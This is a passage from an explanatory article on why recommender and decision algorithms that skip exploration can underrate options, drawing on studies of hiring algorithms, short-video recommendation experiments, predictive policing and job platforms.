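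Li and colleagues also compared the algorithms among applicants who had been interviewed. Where the two algorithms disagreed, the applicants that the exploring algorithm ranked higher did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The study therefore gives good evidence that exploration changes who gets an interview, but much weaker evidence about whether the greedy algorithm passed over better applicants.

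The replay also changes how the algorithms learn. In an example from Li and colleagues, the exploring algorithm selects 50 theatre graduates to interview, but the company had interviewed only five of them. The algorithm gets only those five results, so its estimate for theatre graduates stays uncertain for longer and it keeps selecting more of them. If the five were better than the other 45, it will also overrate the group. A live system would not have this problem, but the researchers did not run one. Li and colleagues also simulated changes in applicants' quality and found that exploring algorithms learned about the changes more effectively.

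Finally, the algorithms learn to predict the company's own hiring decisions. If interviewers underrate a group, more interviews will not correct the error, because the data will contain more of the same unfair rejections. Some companies add another error by training their models to treat everyone who did not get an interview as a failed candidate, so a past decision not to interview someone counts as evidence against similar applicants. Li and colleagues avoided this second error by training only on interviewed applicants.

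### What exploration is worth to a video platform

A recommender system learns mostly from reactions to the items it shows. In 2018, Chaney and colleagues found in simulations that training on such data can make users' behaviour more alike without serving them better. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues used a theoretical model to examine how recommendations and users' interests can reinforce each other. Neither study measured these effects on a live platform.

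*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports field experiments by Google researchers on a short-video platform with billions of users. They tested whether showing new and little-watched videos brings later benefits. An ordinary A/B test, which gives two random groups of users different versions of a system, is poorly suited to this. If exploration in one group turns an unknown video into a success, the system will recommend it to the other group too, and the difference between the groups disappears.

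The researchers therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For instance, 5% of users might see only a random 5% of the videos, while a comparison group of the same size sees only another 5%. One group had the usual system, and the other had a system that reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once it had received a set number of positive reactions, and the researchers counted only later reactions.

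| Positive reactions after the help ended | Period | Change in the number of videos that passed this level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

These results come close to a direct observation of underrated actions. Many videos that the usual system would have shown to almost no one did well once they were shown, and some became extremely popular. However, part of the increase came from creators in the exploring group producing more successful videos. Early reactions can also lead to more recommendations, so a video's later popularity may partly reflect its head start.

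Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger supply of successful videos by hiding a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. They infer that adding videos would raise satisfaction, but acknowledge that the effect may level off. Hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, which a system that doesn't explore would keep.

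In a third experiment, a version of Thompson sampling ranked videos for 0.3% of traffic over six weeks. It raised positive reactions to new videos by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied users also increased. Satisfaction in both experiments was predicted from user surveys. The third experiment was an ordinary A/B test, so any benefit from newly discovered videos could have spread to the comparison group and made the measured gain too small.

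### Other causes of the same pattern

A system that rarely picks an option may be locked in, but the option may also be worse, the system may have copied a human prejudice from its first training data, or it may have too little capacity to try everything. Semsar and colleagues raise limited capacity as an objection to a simulation by Chapman and colleagues, in which PredPol seemed to create hotspots from evenly spread crime. Police went to only ten regions, so patrols would have been concentrated even if the model had rated all regions equally.

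Greedy choice can also do badly when every estimate is correct. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports simulations based on data from Timee, a Japanese platform for short-term jobs. With a greedy recommender, the job-finding rate was 57.6% per round. Fixed limits on how often the system could show each item raised it to 64.2%. Such limits can help without improving the system's estimates. Even if a recommender predicts workers' preferences accurately, sending 100 workers to the same job with ten places means 90 of them miss out.

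To tell these explanations apart, someone has to observe the option that the system avoids. The bank in the earlier example could lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants without a credit history. It would expect about 92 repayments, give or take three, if their true repayment rate is 92%, and about 78, give or take four, if it is 78%, so the trial would usually show which rate is right. But at the lower rate about 22 loans would go unpaid, and the bank cannot know the rate beforehand.

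Where a random trial is unacceptable, differences between decision makers can provide some of the same information. A lenient loan officer approves some people whom a strict one would reject, and if chance decides who handles each application, the extra loans show how often such people repay. Li and colleagues used strict and lenient recruiters in the same way. This method works only for borderline cases, because there are no outcomes to observe for people whom even the most lenient officer rejects. It also stops working if a company replaces all its officers with one algorithm that applies the same cut-off to everyone.
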